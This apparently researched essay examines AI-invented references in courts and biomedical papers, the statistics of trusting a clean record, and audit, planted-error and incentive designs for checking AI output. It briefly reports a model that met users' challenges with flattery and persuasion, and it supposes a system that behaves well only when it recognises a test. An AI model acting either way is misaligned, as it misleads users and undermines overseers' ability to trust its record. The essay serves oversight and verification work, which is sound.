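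Clients pay a large firm partly so that they don't have to redo its work. The firm's name suggests that somebody competent has checked the report, and clients can reasonably rely on it if somebody usually has. But a consultant may assume that a colleague did the checking, just as the television team assumed that the fact-checkers had. Neither case shows whether the consultants trusted the model, ran out of time or left the checking to someone else, so both are weak evidence about trust in AI. They are somewhat better evidence about trust in the firm, because the clients had little else to judge the reports by unless they looked up the references themselves.

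Courts are better placed to catch a fake, because the opposing lawyer has good reason to look up any case cited. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a database of more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts dealt with AI errors, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. The number grew quickly until late 2025, then levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, or about four a day. This doesn't necessarily mean that lawyers have stopped getting worse at checking, because the database counts only the fakes that courts noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written material.

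In these cases, the lawyer was usually the one who missed the fake. Trust in the model is an obvious explanation, though it doesn't fit every case well. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised to stop, and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", in the words of one justice. He had just seen the tool fail and knew that a court was watching. He may have quickly trusted the tool again, as people in the automation studies did, but he may equally have been careless about everything he filed.

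### Famous cases are a biased sample

Schön, Dookhan and Relotius all had good reputations and got away with fabrication for years. These cases alone are weak evidence that their reputations allowed them to, since people remember the cases partly because the fabricators were admired. An obscure reporter who invents a quotation rarely prompts an official inquiry.

Suppose checkers receive 1,000 fakes from admired producers and 1,000 from unknown ones, and accept half of each. If the press later reports one in ten of the accepted fakes from admired producers and one in a hundred of those from unknown producers, readers will hear about 50 fakes from admired producers and five from unknown ones. About 91% of the reported cases will involve an admired producer, even though reputation had no effect on whether a fake was accepted.

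The bias could also run the other way. If trust prevents people from exposing a fake, the cases in which trust mattered most will never appear in any collection. But fame can make exposure more likely, since other scientists are keener to examine a breakthrough than a minor result. Famous cases alone can't show which of these effects is larger.

To estimate the effect of reputation, we would need to know how many fakes from each group checkers caught at the start, but fakes caught that early rarely make the news. We would also need to know how often trust was justified. The commission found no other case like Relotius's at *Der Spiegel*, so editors who trusted their reporters were usually right. A rule that would have stopped Relotius might have required the magazine to spend many hours checking honest work.

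Fabrication may also have helped create the reputations that supposedly protected Dookhan, Relotius and Schön. Dookhan was fast partly because she skipped tests, Relotius's stories were perfect partly because he made them up, and Schön's measurements matched his theories because he had produced some of the data from formulas.

Managers' responses to the first warning are better evidence of reputation's influence than the fact that a fake got through. At Bell Labs, the drug laboratory and *Der Spiegel*, managers heard about specific problems and chose an innocent explanation. They thought Schön was disorganised, Dookhan was rushing and Moreno was being difficult. This resembles the benefit of the doubt that peer reviewers seem to give famous authors. But managers may also prefer innocent explanations for any employee, because the alternative is a scandal. We don't have a record of how these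 managers responded to similar warnings about less admired colleagues.

### Counting fakes without choosing the famous ones

Screening every paper in a large collection avoids part of this problem, because the researchers do not pick papers for their authors' fame. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues reported such a screening in a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Topaz described the work to Lin (2026) in a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机* ("AI sets off a research crisis in biomedicine").

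A team checked more than 125 million references in 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers. It found about four invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 by early 2026. At the time of the screening, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers. In the worst example, a paper in a cancer journal, 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fake.

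Topaz says the study did not establish the cause of the increase. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of language models in late 2022 and 2023, given the months between submission and publication. Zhao and colleagues also found a rise starting at that time. But companies that write papers for paying customers and changes in how journals review papers may also have contributed.

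The two teams' estimates of the number of invented references differ greatly. Topaz gives average rates of 16.7 per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, which implies about 2,600 to 4,100 in all the papers his team screened. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 147,000 for 2025 alone. Their four collections include preprints as well as biomedical papers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Topaz's team used several rounds of checking to avoid flagging genuine references as fake, so it may have missed many fakes. The statistical estimate by Zhao and colleagues could instead include some references that are real but hard to find.

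Topaz's higher figure for review articles, which summarise other research, is worrying because doctors rely on them for treatment guidelines. But it doesn't show that reviewers check these articles less, since, as Topaz notes, review articles have longer reference lists. If their lists are 57% longer on average, each reference is as likely to be fake as one in any other paper.

These counts are strong evidence that invented references routinely get through, but weak evidence that reputation is the reason. Topaz points to earlier research that found errors in about a quarter of references in medical papers, which suggests that peer reviewers don't usually check references. If they skip them for everyone, a famous author has no advantage. Researchers could test this better with the same data by comparing how long invented references survive in papers by highly cited and little-known authors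 in the same journal, after allowing for how many people read each paper.

### When time, access or incentives explain the missed check

A person who distrusts a source may still fail to check it because she has no time, cannot get the evidence or has nothing to gain. All three explanations apply to the human cases. The drug laboratory had a heavy caseload, Schön's raw data no longer existed, and a magazine editor in Hamburg could not easily visit an Iraqi prison. *Der Spiegel*'s commission noted that the risk of undetected invention in a feature rises with distance from the place it describes.

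Experiments on AI users suggest that trust and these other causes operate together. In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, researchers warned some students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and others that it struggles with complex mathematics. The first group became significantly more likely to check ChatGPT's summaries, but the warning about mathematics made no significant difference. Some students said they trusted AI with mathematics, and others said they had checked less because of the time limit. The time limit alone should have made both warnings fail, unless checking the mathematics took longer.

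Incentives also matter. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who did not validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Such a worker might think poorly of the AI and still pass on its output. In another experiment, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School paid people for correct answers and told them after each task whether they had been right. Both measures reduced people's deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it, so a lack of incentive or feedback does not fully explain it.

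Attitudes to AI may account for some of the rest. In a study co-authored by Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University, people classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the guidance came from AI, people with a favourable view of AI did worse than the others, but there was no such difference among those who thought it came from humans. Attitudes were not assigned at random, so people who like AI might simply be worse at the task, but the contrast between the two groups makes that less likely. The result is evidence about the reputation of AI in general rather than the record of any one system.

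Asking the source for an explanation does little to solve these problems. Relotius answered his doubters with charm and forged evidence, and Dookhan corrected mislabelled samples on the spot, claiming to remember the right numbers. Language models can behave similarly. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged AI answers they thought were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other forms of persuasion.

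Even a sceptic who checks citations can miss a fake one. Topaz, who studies AI, knew that language models invent references, so he made a point of checking every citation when he used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. But the chatbot had added an invented one, and he missed it through several rounds of revision. The journal's editor asked him about it.

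## What a clean record proves about the next output

Suppose the analyst's system has produced a briefing with ten references every working day for eight months, about 1,600 references in all. For the first two weeks, she checked the title, authors and journal of every reference against a library catalogue, and all 100 were real. Then she stopped checking. How much can she infer from those 100 checks about the tenth reference in today's briefing?

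### What 100 clean checks rule out

A system that sometimes invents references can still produce 100 real ones in a row. If it invents a share *p* of its references, independently of one another, the chance that *n* perfect checks all find real papers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run had less than a 5% chance of happening. When *n* is above about 30, the answer is close to

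95% upper bound on *p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

The analyst's 100 clean checks are therefore consistent with a fabrication rate of up to 3%. At that rate, about one briefing in four would contain an invented reference. Even 1,000 clean checks would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about five invented references among the 1,600.

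The 1,500 references she never looked up add nothing to *n*. The lack of complaints about them is only weak evidence that they are real, because few people report fakes. Publishers had corrected or retracted fewer than 2% of the biomedical papers in which Topaz's team found invented references. If she received complaints about 2% of her system's fakes, 1,500 references without a complaint would provide about as much evidence as 30 checks.

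A clean record also proves less when the check is crude. If a check catches only a share *d* of fabrications, the bound on the fabrication rate becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). Suppose the analyst had tested only whether each link opened a real paper. That test would have caught at most 67% of the fakes in Ansari's collection. At a 67% catch rate, 100 clean tests would allow a fabrication rate of up to about 4.5%.

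The formula also assumes that fabrications occur independently. If they come in clusters, 100 references from ten briefings count as fewer than 100 independent checks. In the extreme case, where each briefing's references are either all real or all invented, she has in effect made ten checks, and the upper bound is 26%.

### The expected rate

The upper bound is close to the worst case that fits the evidence, not the most reasonable estimate. A Bayesian analysis gives an estimate by starting from a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate seemed before any checks, and updating it with the results. The simplest prior is uniform, meaning that every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally likely at the start. After *n* clean checks, the chance that the next reference is invented is then

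expected rate = 1 ÷ (*n* + 2).

With no checks, the uniform prior gives a probability of one half, which is far too high for a working product. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) criticise the uniform prior for this reason in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They also show that the choice of prior matters a great deal when the event has never occurred. The last column of the table uses another standard prior, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%.

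| Clean checks | 95% upper bound | Expected rate, uniform prior | Expected rate, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.10% | 0.05% |

Both priors are supposed to represent ignorance, yet one gives an expected rate about twice the other's, however many clean checks there are. Winkler and colleagues recommend using what is already known instead. Their example is a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The 3 ÷ *n* formula allows a risk as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues start from the old agent's risk, give it the weight of only 28 patients' evidence, and get an expected risk of 0.022% for the new one.

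That is a surprisingly large fall after 167 patients. It happens because their prior gives the new agent a very high chance of being almost harmless and a small chance of being much worse than the old one, and the clean run mostly rules out the bad possibility. A different prior could give a noticeably different figure, so anyone who reports an expected rate should also report the prior.

Using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To estimate how likely she was to be ill, Smith needed the test's false alarm rate, but the test had not yet raised a false alarm. Using the upper bound on that rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the expected rate gave 5.3%. Assuming more false alarms had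 made her illness seem less likely. Similarly, an analyst who assumes the worst about a reference checker's false alarms could too easily dismiss its first warning.

For deciding whether a check is worth its cost, the expected rate is the right figure, because the average saving is proportional to it.

### How checking less improves the apparent record

So far the analyst has counted her checks. Organisations often just count the problems that come to light and compare them with the amount of work done. The result depends on how hard they look:

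apparent rate = true rate × share checked × detection rate.

Suppose the department's system produces 1,000 references a month and fabricates 1% of them, and a check catches a fabricated reference 80% of the time. The system stays the same, but the department starts checking fewer references.

| Share checked | Fabrications found per month | Apparent rate | Fabrications missed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
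| 100% | 8 | 0.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.08% | 9.2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.008% | 9.9 |

When checking falls from 100% to 10%, the record looks ten times better, but the department misses more than four times as many fabrications. A manager who mistakes the better record for progress may cut checking again. At 1%, the department finds about one fabrication a year and misses about 119.

The department can correct for this by dividing the fabrications found by the number of references checked. With 10% of references checked, that is an average of 0.8 out of 100, the same rate as before. But a smaller sample is noisier. With 100 checks a month, the department would find nothing in about 45% of months, and a manager could easily mistake two or three clean months for an improvement.

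Even this corrected figure can make the system look more reliable than it is if people become worse at spotting fakes as they find fewer of them, as happened with rare targets in visual search. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 60%, the share of checked references identified as fake would drop from 0.8% to 0.6% even though the system hadn't changed. The department could discover this only by measuring the detection rate separately.

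### When the next task is different

A clean record is evidence about the kinds of task that produced it. The analyst's 100 references may all have concerned job training, a subject with a large literature. Suppose her system invents 0.1% of references on well-covered subjects and 5% on obscure ones. If she looks up 100 references on job training, she has a 90% chance of finding no invented ones. When the minister asks about a little-studied fishing subsidy, the same system invents references at 50 times the rate.

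People tend to treat an AI's success on one task as evidence about other tasks, even where it does not apply. *Human Learning about AI* (2025) proposes that people assume that what is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Human difficulty is usually a good guide to what a person can do, since someone who can solve difficult equations can probably do simple sums. Dreyfuss and Raux tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, solved 82% of them and did about as well on those people found hard as on those they found easy. Participants nevertheless predicted that it would solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. After seeing it solve one problem, they raised their expectations for another more if the first was hard for humans.

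A second experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a randomly chosen person, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems, while people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones. The best final choice was to use people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones. When the AI had a name, "Morgan", and a human-like presentation, 34% of participants chose it for both, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. The share making the best choice was 55% with the human-like presentation and 73% with the black box.

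Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier and larger sample, the black-box presentation again reduced the share who chose the AI for everything but did not increase the share who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many participants misjudged which set of problems was harder for people. The success rates come from an old model, but the mistake is in how people reason from a record, so better models will not necessarily correct it. They could make it worse by producing more impressive successes. An analyst who has seen her system work through a difficult statistical argument may think it very unlikely to get a list of references wrong.

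People also overreact in the other direction. In an interview with MIT IDE, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux said that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". He and Dreyfuss showed about 900 current or expecting parents some failed answers from a highly accurate parenting chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but one group saw misunderstandings that a person might make, and the other saw stranger ones. The strange mistakes lowered expectations of the chatbot by 80% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

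An invented reference with a sensible title looks like a mistake a tired colleague might make. If the parents' reactions are a guide, finding one might damage the analyst's trust less than a silly spelling mistake would, even though the invented reference is much better evidence about the system's other references.

Dreyfuss and Raux also show how a wrong belief can sustain itself. In their theoretical model, a firm that gives the AI no work never sees how it performs, so an unreasonably low opinion of it can last indefinitely. A user who accepts every reference without checking also gets no evidence of how the AI performs, so an unreasonably high opinion can last just as long.

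### A new version under the old name

A vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The analyst would then trust the product as much as before, even though she had only checked the old model's output. The new model might be better overall and still invent more references, for instance because it cites more sources per page or answers questions that the old one declined.

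The old record is still useful, since a vendor's successive models probably have a good deal in common. She can count it as fewer observations than it contains, as Winkler and colleagues did with the data on the old contrast agent. Suppose 1,000 clean checks of the old version gave an expected fabrication rate of 0.1%, and one of the first 50 references from the new version is invented.

| How she treats the old record | Expected rate for the new version |
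|---|---|
| As 1,000 checks of the new version | 0.2% |
| As worth 50 checks in all | 1.1% |
| As irrelevant, with a uniform prior | 3.8% |

If she gives the old record full weight, a serious warning barely changes her estimate, but if she ignores the record, a single fake makes the system look very unreliable. The middle row seems the most sensible, but the figure of 50 is a judgement. It should be higher if earlier updates left the fabrication rate about the same, and lower if they changed it a lot.

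### A source that waits for high stakes

A record can also mislead because the source wants it to. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The theory assumes that:

- the adviser knows the truth, and lying costs nothing in itself
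- a friend always tells the truth
- they deal with each other repeatedly, over decisions of varying importance
- after each decision, the listener finds out whether the adviser lied.

Under these assumptions, one lie exposes an enemy for good, so he should not waste it on something trivial. Suppose he would gain 1 unit by lying about a minor matter today and 20 units by lying about a major one next month. If he lies today, he loses the chance to gain 20. He does better to give good advice until the major decision and then lie, when the listener has his long record of truthful advice to reassure her.

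How strongly a clean record indicates loyalty depends on how enemies behave when little is at stake. Suppose one adviser in five is a friend, and friends always tell the truth. If enemies lied at random half the time, ten truthful messages in a row would raise the chance that the adviser was a friend from 20% to 99.6%. If every enemy tells the truth until the major decision, friends and enemies produce identical records, so the chance stays at 20%. In theory the chance falls between these two figures because, as Morris (1997) explains, the enemy sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

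Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested a version of this with 20 rounds, one of which counted more than the others. Some senders were machines that always told the truth, and the rest were people who gained when the receiver made a wrong decision. Receivers learned after every round whether the sender had lied. In the published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) report that the human senders told the truth up to the important round and then lied in it roughly 25% of the time. This tactic earned more than the others they observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the important round.

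The receivers' confidence was misplaced. In one variant, only a fifth of senders were honest machines. If a quarter of the other four-fifths used the tactic, a sender with a clean record at the important round was about as likely to be a deceiver as an honest machine.

An honest adviser is sometimes wrong, so a single false statement doesn't prove hostility. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's theory to advisers with imperfect information, such as financial gurus, and shows that a dishonest one can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

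Most fabrication by AI systems needs no such motive. A language model can invent a reference in a trivial briefing as easily as in an important one. Sobel's assumption about feedback also fails, because the analyst usually never learns whether a reference was real. The theory would matter more for a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test, because a record made up of recognisable tests would be weak evidence about its other work.

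The theory doesn't fit Schön, Relotius and Dookhan very well either, because they did not build their reputations on honest work and then use them to get one big lie believed.

### Which records deserve weight

Records are still worth using because they help predict fabrication. Suppose the analyst has time for 100 checks and uses two systems. One has passed 1,000 checks without a fabrication, and the other has failed two out of 100. With a uniform prior, their expected fabrication rates are about 0.1% and 2.9%. If she ignores the records and splits her checks equally, she can expect to find about 1.5 fabrications, about half the 2.9 she can expect if she checks only the second system.

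A record deserves the most weight when someone checked each output against an independent source and those outputs resemble the next one. For example, 100 references looked up in a catalogue are better evidence about the tenth reference than 1,000 summaries that readers found accurate. A long record from the current version, on the same range of subjects, is better still. How the checker chose what to check also matters, because someone who looked up only famous papers, or only those with working links, has learned little about the rest.

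A record of safe claims is weak evidence for a surprising one. Morris shows that even a well-meaning adviser may hold back a true but startling finding so that people will take her later advice seriously. A scientist might publish conservative results first and radical ones once she has a reputation. Her early record would be spotless, but it wouldn't show how often her radical results are right. A language model can produce a similar record without any such strategy, since most of what users ask it may be routine. If nine references report modest effects and the tenth reports that the programme doubled participants' wages, the analyst should give the system's record on unusual claims more weight than its overall record.

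A vendor's test can be useful if it is large, even though the vendor chose the questions. Suppose a vendor reports 10,000 references on medical subjects with no fabrications. The upper bound on the fabrication rate for that material is 0.03%, a hundred times lower than the bound from the analyst's own 100 checks. But her checks covered the subject she writes about and the way she uses the system. She could reasonably start from the vendor's figure, discount it heavily, and adjust it as she gets her own results. If she found two fakes among her next 100 references, she should trust that result over the vendor's.

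## How checking should change as a model's record grows

A department whose AI system has a good record can keep checking everything, check less according to a rule, or switch to methods that work the same way whoever produced the output. Combining the last two seems best. Automatic checks can cover every output, while people fully check the most important ones and a random sample of the rest.

If people check everything, their opinion of the system can't affect how much they check. But suppose the department's system produces 1,000 references a month and invents one in a thousand. At $20 a check and an 80% detection rate, the department would spend $20,000 a month, or about $25,000 for each invented reference it found. The checkers might also get worse at spotting fakes, as people do with other rare targets.

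### Reducing checks by rule

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling for a similar problem. A buyer tests a random sample from a batch of screws and accepts the batch if the sample contains few enough defects. The international standard ISO 2859-1 adds switching rules, which change the amount of inspection as the supplier's record changes.

The table applies these rules to the analyst, with each week's 50 references as a batch. A batch fails if she finds one invented reference in her sample. The sample sizes are illustrative but follow the standard's usual proportions for a plan that allows no defects.

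| Inspection level | When it applies | References checked per week |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | At the start | 20 |
| Tightened | After two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail | 32 |
| Reduced | After 15 good batches in a row, if production is steady and the person in charge agrees | 8 |

Tightened inspection ends after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail during tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting the product until the supplier fixes the problem. Reduced inspection ends as soon as one batch fails or production becomes irregular.

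Under such a rule, the analyst could check less only on the basis of checks she had made. In fact, she checked less because eight months had passed without complaints. The rule would have required 15 clean weeks, or 300 clean checks, and even those would only have ruled out fabrication rates above about 1%.

The standard doesn't suit references perfectly, because it assumes the buyer can tolerate a small share of defects. If a week's briefings contain one invented reference, a sample of 20 misses it 60% of the time and a sample of 8 misses it 84% of the time, even if the analyst recognises every fake she looks up. Inspection also gives a factory a reason to improve, because rejected batches cost it money. Rejecting a briefing doesn't make a language model more reliable, although its vendor may respond to complaints.

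### What a random audit catches

Audit sampling means fully checking a randomly chosen share of outputs. If people check a share *s* of the outputs with a detection rate *d*, and *k* of the outputs are fabrications, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *s* × *d*)ᵏ.

Each fabrication escapes with probability 1 − *s* × *d*, so the probability that all *k* escape is that number raised to the power *k*. The formula assumes that the department selects each output independently and that catching one fabrication doesn't affect the chance of catching another. The table uses a detection rate of 80%.

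| Fabrications present | 5% audited | 20% audited | All checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 34% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A 5% audit will therefore probably reveal that a system often invents references, but it is almost useless for stopping one particular fake. On average, it misses 24 fabrications for each one it catches. If the minister is going to quote the tenth reference in parliament, somebody has to look it up. Even checking every reference misses one fake in five at this detection rate, so an important reference also needs a more thorough check, such as comparing every detail with the publisher's record.

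The department has to select references at random, since an analyst who picks them may favour ones that look odd or are easy to look up. It can still audit obscure subjects more heavily if it selects at random within each subject and reports the results separately. It should select references only after the system has finished the briefing, so that the system's instructions can't reveal which ones an analyst will check.

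### A floor and a reset

If the department applied the checking rule to one reference at a time, it would eventually stop checking a very good system. At a fabrication rate of 0.1%, a $20 check on a $5,000 reference saves only $4 on average. But the check also helps show whether the rate is still 0.1%, and the rule doesn't count that benefit. Without any checks, the department would have little chance of noticing if the system got worse.

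This is a good reason to always audit some minimum share of references, however good the model's record. With 1,000 references a month, a 5% minimum means 50 checks, which cost $1,000 and save about $200 in avoided losses. The other $800 pays for evidence about the system. If the audits found no fabrications for a year, the department could rule out fabrication rates above about 0.6%, allowing for fakes that the checks would miss. Whether that evidence is worth $800 a month depends on how much damage an undetected decline could do. The 5% figure is a judgement, and a department with far fewer references would need to check a larger share to learn anything useful.

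An analyst who checks only a fixed minimum of references will be slow to notice a sudden change. Suppose an update raises the fabrication rate from almost zero to 2%. If she is on reduced inspection and checks 8 references a week, she has a 12% chance of catching a fake each week, so she will take about eight weeks on average to catch one. If she checks 20 a week, she will take less than four weeks, and if she checks all 50, less than two.

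The department should therefore return to normal inspection, or check everything for a while, whenever the vendor changes the model or the work moves to a new kind of subject. Manufacturers similarly end reduced inspection when production becomes irregular. The department can ask its vendor to announce changes to the model and run a fixed set of test questions each week to detect some unannounced changes.

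Checking should also increase when an audit finds a fabrication, and it should extend to the unchecked references in the same batch. One fake in a sample of 8 from a batch of 50 suggests there are more among the other 42.

### Planted errors and pay

An audit works only if the people doing it stay alert. This is especially hard for airport screeners because almost no bag contains a bomb. Software called threat image projection inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she found it. The planted images make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. The laboratory research that Becker and colleagues reviewed supports this method, provided the planted targets resemble the real ones.

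A department could similarly plant invented references in its briefings. Those planted in the audited sample would measure the detection rate, while those spread across all the briefings would also show how often a fake goes undetected because nobody looks it up. If checkers caught 16 of 20 planted references, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Before a briefing went to the minister, the department would have to remove any planted references its staff had missed.

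Planted errors could also help with the incentive problem that Bastani and Cachon identified, in which paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Paying people for their accuracy on randomly audited items doesn't solve it, because an audited reference is still almost certain to be real whether or not the analyst checked it. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a share ρ of tasks and paying a bonus *b* for each one the worker corrects. A rational worker then chooses the effort *e* at which

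ρ × μ(*b*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here μ(*b*) is the bonus's value to the worker, *q*(*e*) is the chance that her effort catches an error, and *c*(*e*) is the burden of that effort. The primes mark rates of change, so she adds effort until the burden of a little more equals the value it adds to her expected bonus. The AI's error rate does not appear in the equation, so this incentive does not weaken as the AI improves.

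Suppose 2% of the analyst's references are planted fakes, a check costs her $20 of effort, and it catches 80% of fakes. She gains from checking once the bonus reaches $1,250 per planted fake caught. The department would pay it on only 1.6% of references, so the average cost is $20 per reference. If the department instead paid only for catching the model's own fabrications, and the model fabricated 0.1% of references, the bonus would have to be $25,000 per catch.

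This calculation assumes that people can't tell planted errors from ordinary output. Yin and colleagues suggest altering real AI output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. The calculation also ignores that an analyst could easily cheat by rejecting every reference to collect every bonus. To prevent this, the department would have to deduct money for each genuine reference she rejected. Staff might also resent being tricked by their employer.

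### Practising with a system that fails

Training can expose people to failures before they depend on a system. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support with an automated aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of the students saw it miss two of ten faults, while the others saw it work perfectly.

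In the test that followed, the aid first missed a fault after nine correct alarms. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. Despite the warning, the first group apparently began checking the aid closely only after experiencing a miss.

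The training didn't help with a different kind of failure, in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. This happened at the end of the test, and 74% of the students followed the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who noticed the mistake had previously checked 89% of the relevant readings on average, while those who followed the diagnosis had checked 49%. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

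The study had only 23 usable participants, but the difference at the first miss was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a companion study that tested training with wrong diagnoses. Students who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without properly verifying them. In their own research, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a run of good performance did.

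Useful training for the analyst would cover several kinds of fabrication, since practice with non-existent papers may not prepare her to spot an invented result attributed to a real paper. The training would take some hours of staff time. The students were tested straight after their training, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

### Warnings and displays of doubt

Warnings are much cheaper than training, but only one of the two warnings tested in the Boston University experiment clearly increased checking. Chi Vu, a co-author, told Scientific American that the message "was overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI for certain tasks.

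More general warnings seem to be weaker still. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A simple disclaimer made no difference. Warning people in advance about AI-generated information lowered their trust in it but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence on their reasoning.

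Another idea is to show how confident the AI is. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed 192 people AI answers to eight difficult medical questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Some people saw no measure of uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words the model was least sure of.

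The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, and the diagram made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. No display reliably improved accuracy, although the questions may have been too hard for most people to answer correctly even with a search. The diagram may have reduced checking because it looked as if somebody had already checked the answer. But the scores came from the model itself, so they were not an independent check.

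Showing people the original text works better than showing them an AI's explanation. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, asked people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles, about 30% of which were wrong. Some people had the full article, some had the three most relevant paragraphs, and some had an AI's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs saved time, and people judged about as accurately with them as with the full article. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them caught fewer errors. Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may still be better for complicated answers.

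A tool that makes checking easier can also change how people feel about a chatbot. Liao and Sundar compared four versions of a chatbot in *Chat but Verify*, one with no way to verify its answers, one with a verification cue, one with a compulsory check and one with an optional check. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that such tools can make users more sceptical. That would help the analyst only if she then looked up the right reference.

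### Judging before the source can influence the answer

People may also defer less if they form their own view before they see the AI's answer. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance. Deciding first takes longer, because people have to do some of the work the AI was supposed to save them. It may not teach them much either. In experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, people who decided first and then saw an AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who only found out whether they were right.

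The analyst could use this method for the programme's cost, which she can estimate before opening the briefing, but not for whether a paper exists. For references, Trattner's distinction between tasks that people can complete by copying the AI's verdict and tasks that require them to make the check is more useful. People can answer yes to "Have you verified this reference?" on a form without verifying anything. A form that requires the paper's library catalogue number is harder to fake, provided somebody compares a few of the numbers with the catalogue. Trattner's theory predicts that such tasks make people check regardless of their opinion of the AI, but so far he has tested it only in simulations.

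Hiding the source is another way to keep its reputation from influencing a checker. The analyst knows which system she uses, but she could send its references to a colleague in a list that also includes references chosen by people. The colleague couldn't use the source's record to decide how much to check, so the department can use that record to set the size of the audit and hide the source only from the person who does the checking. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI-generated references. In Okike's trial, hiding famous names made reviewers harsher but didn't help them find more planted errors, so hiding the source may improve fairness more than detection.

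A label saying that a person has checked the material can make readers less watchful. One student interviewed for *Verified, not generated* had been waiting for a mistake until she saw the label. "After that," she said, "I relaxed and actually learned." She was right to relax if the teaching assistant had checked everything the student relied on. A label on the analyst's briefing should therefore list the references she looked up, so that the minister doesn't assume she checked them all.

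### Automatic checks and computer-checked proof

A program that compares references with a library catalogue applies the same test to every reference, whether the AI system is new or has eight years of good results. It is cheap enough for the department to run on everything. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of genuine references. Out of 1,000 references a month, it would flag about ten genuine ones and perhaps one fake. A person could investigate these for about $220, compared with $20,000 to check every reference by hand.

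Such a program can show that a paper exists, but not that the paper supports the claim in the briefing. If the analyst stops looking at references that the program passes, the program's good record becomes a new reason for complacency. The random audit should therefore include references that the program has passed.

Mathematics has a much stronger source-blind check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. A proof that relies on a non-existent theorem fails this check, whoever or whatever wrote it.

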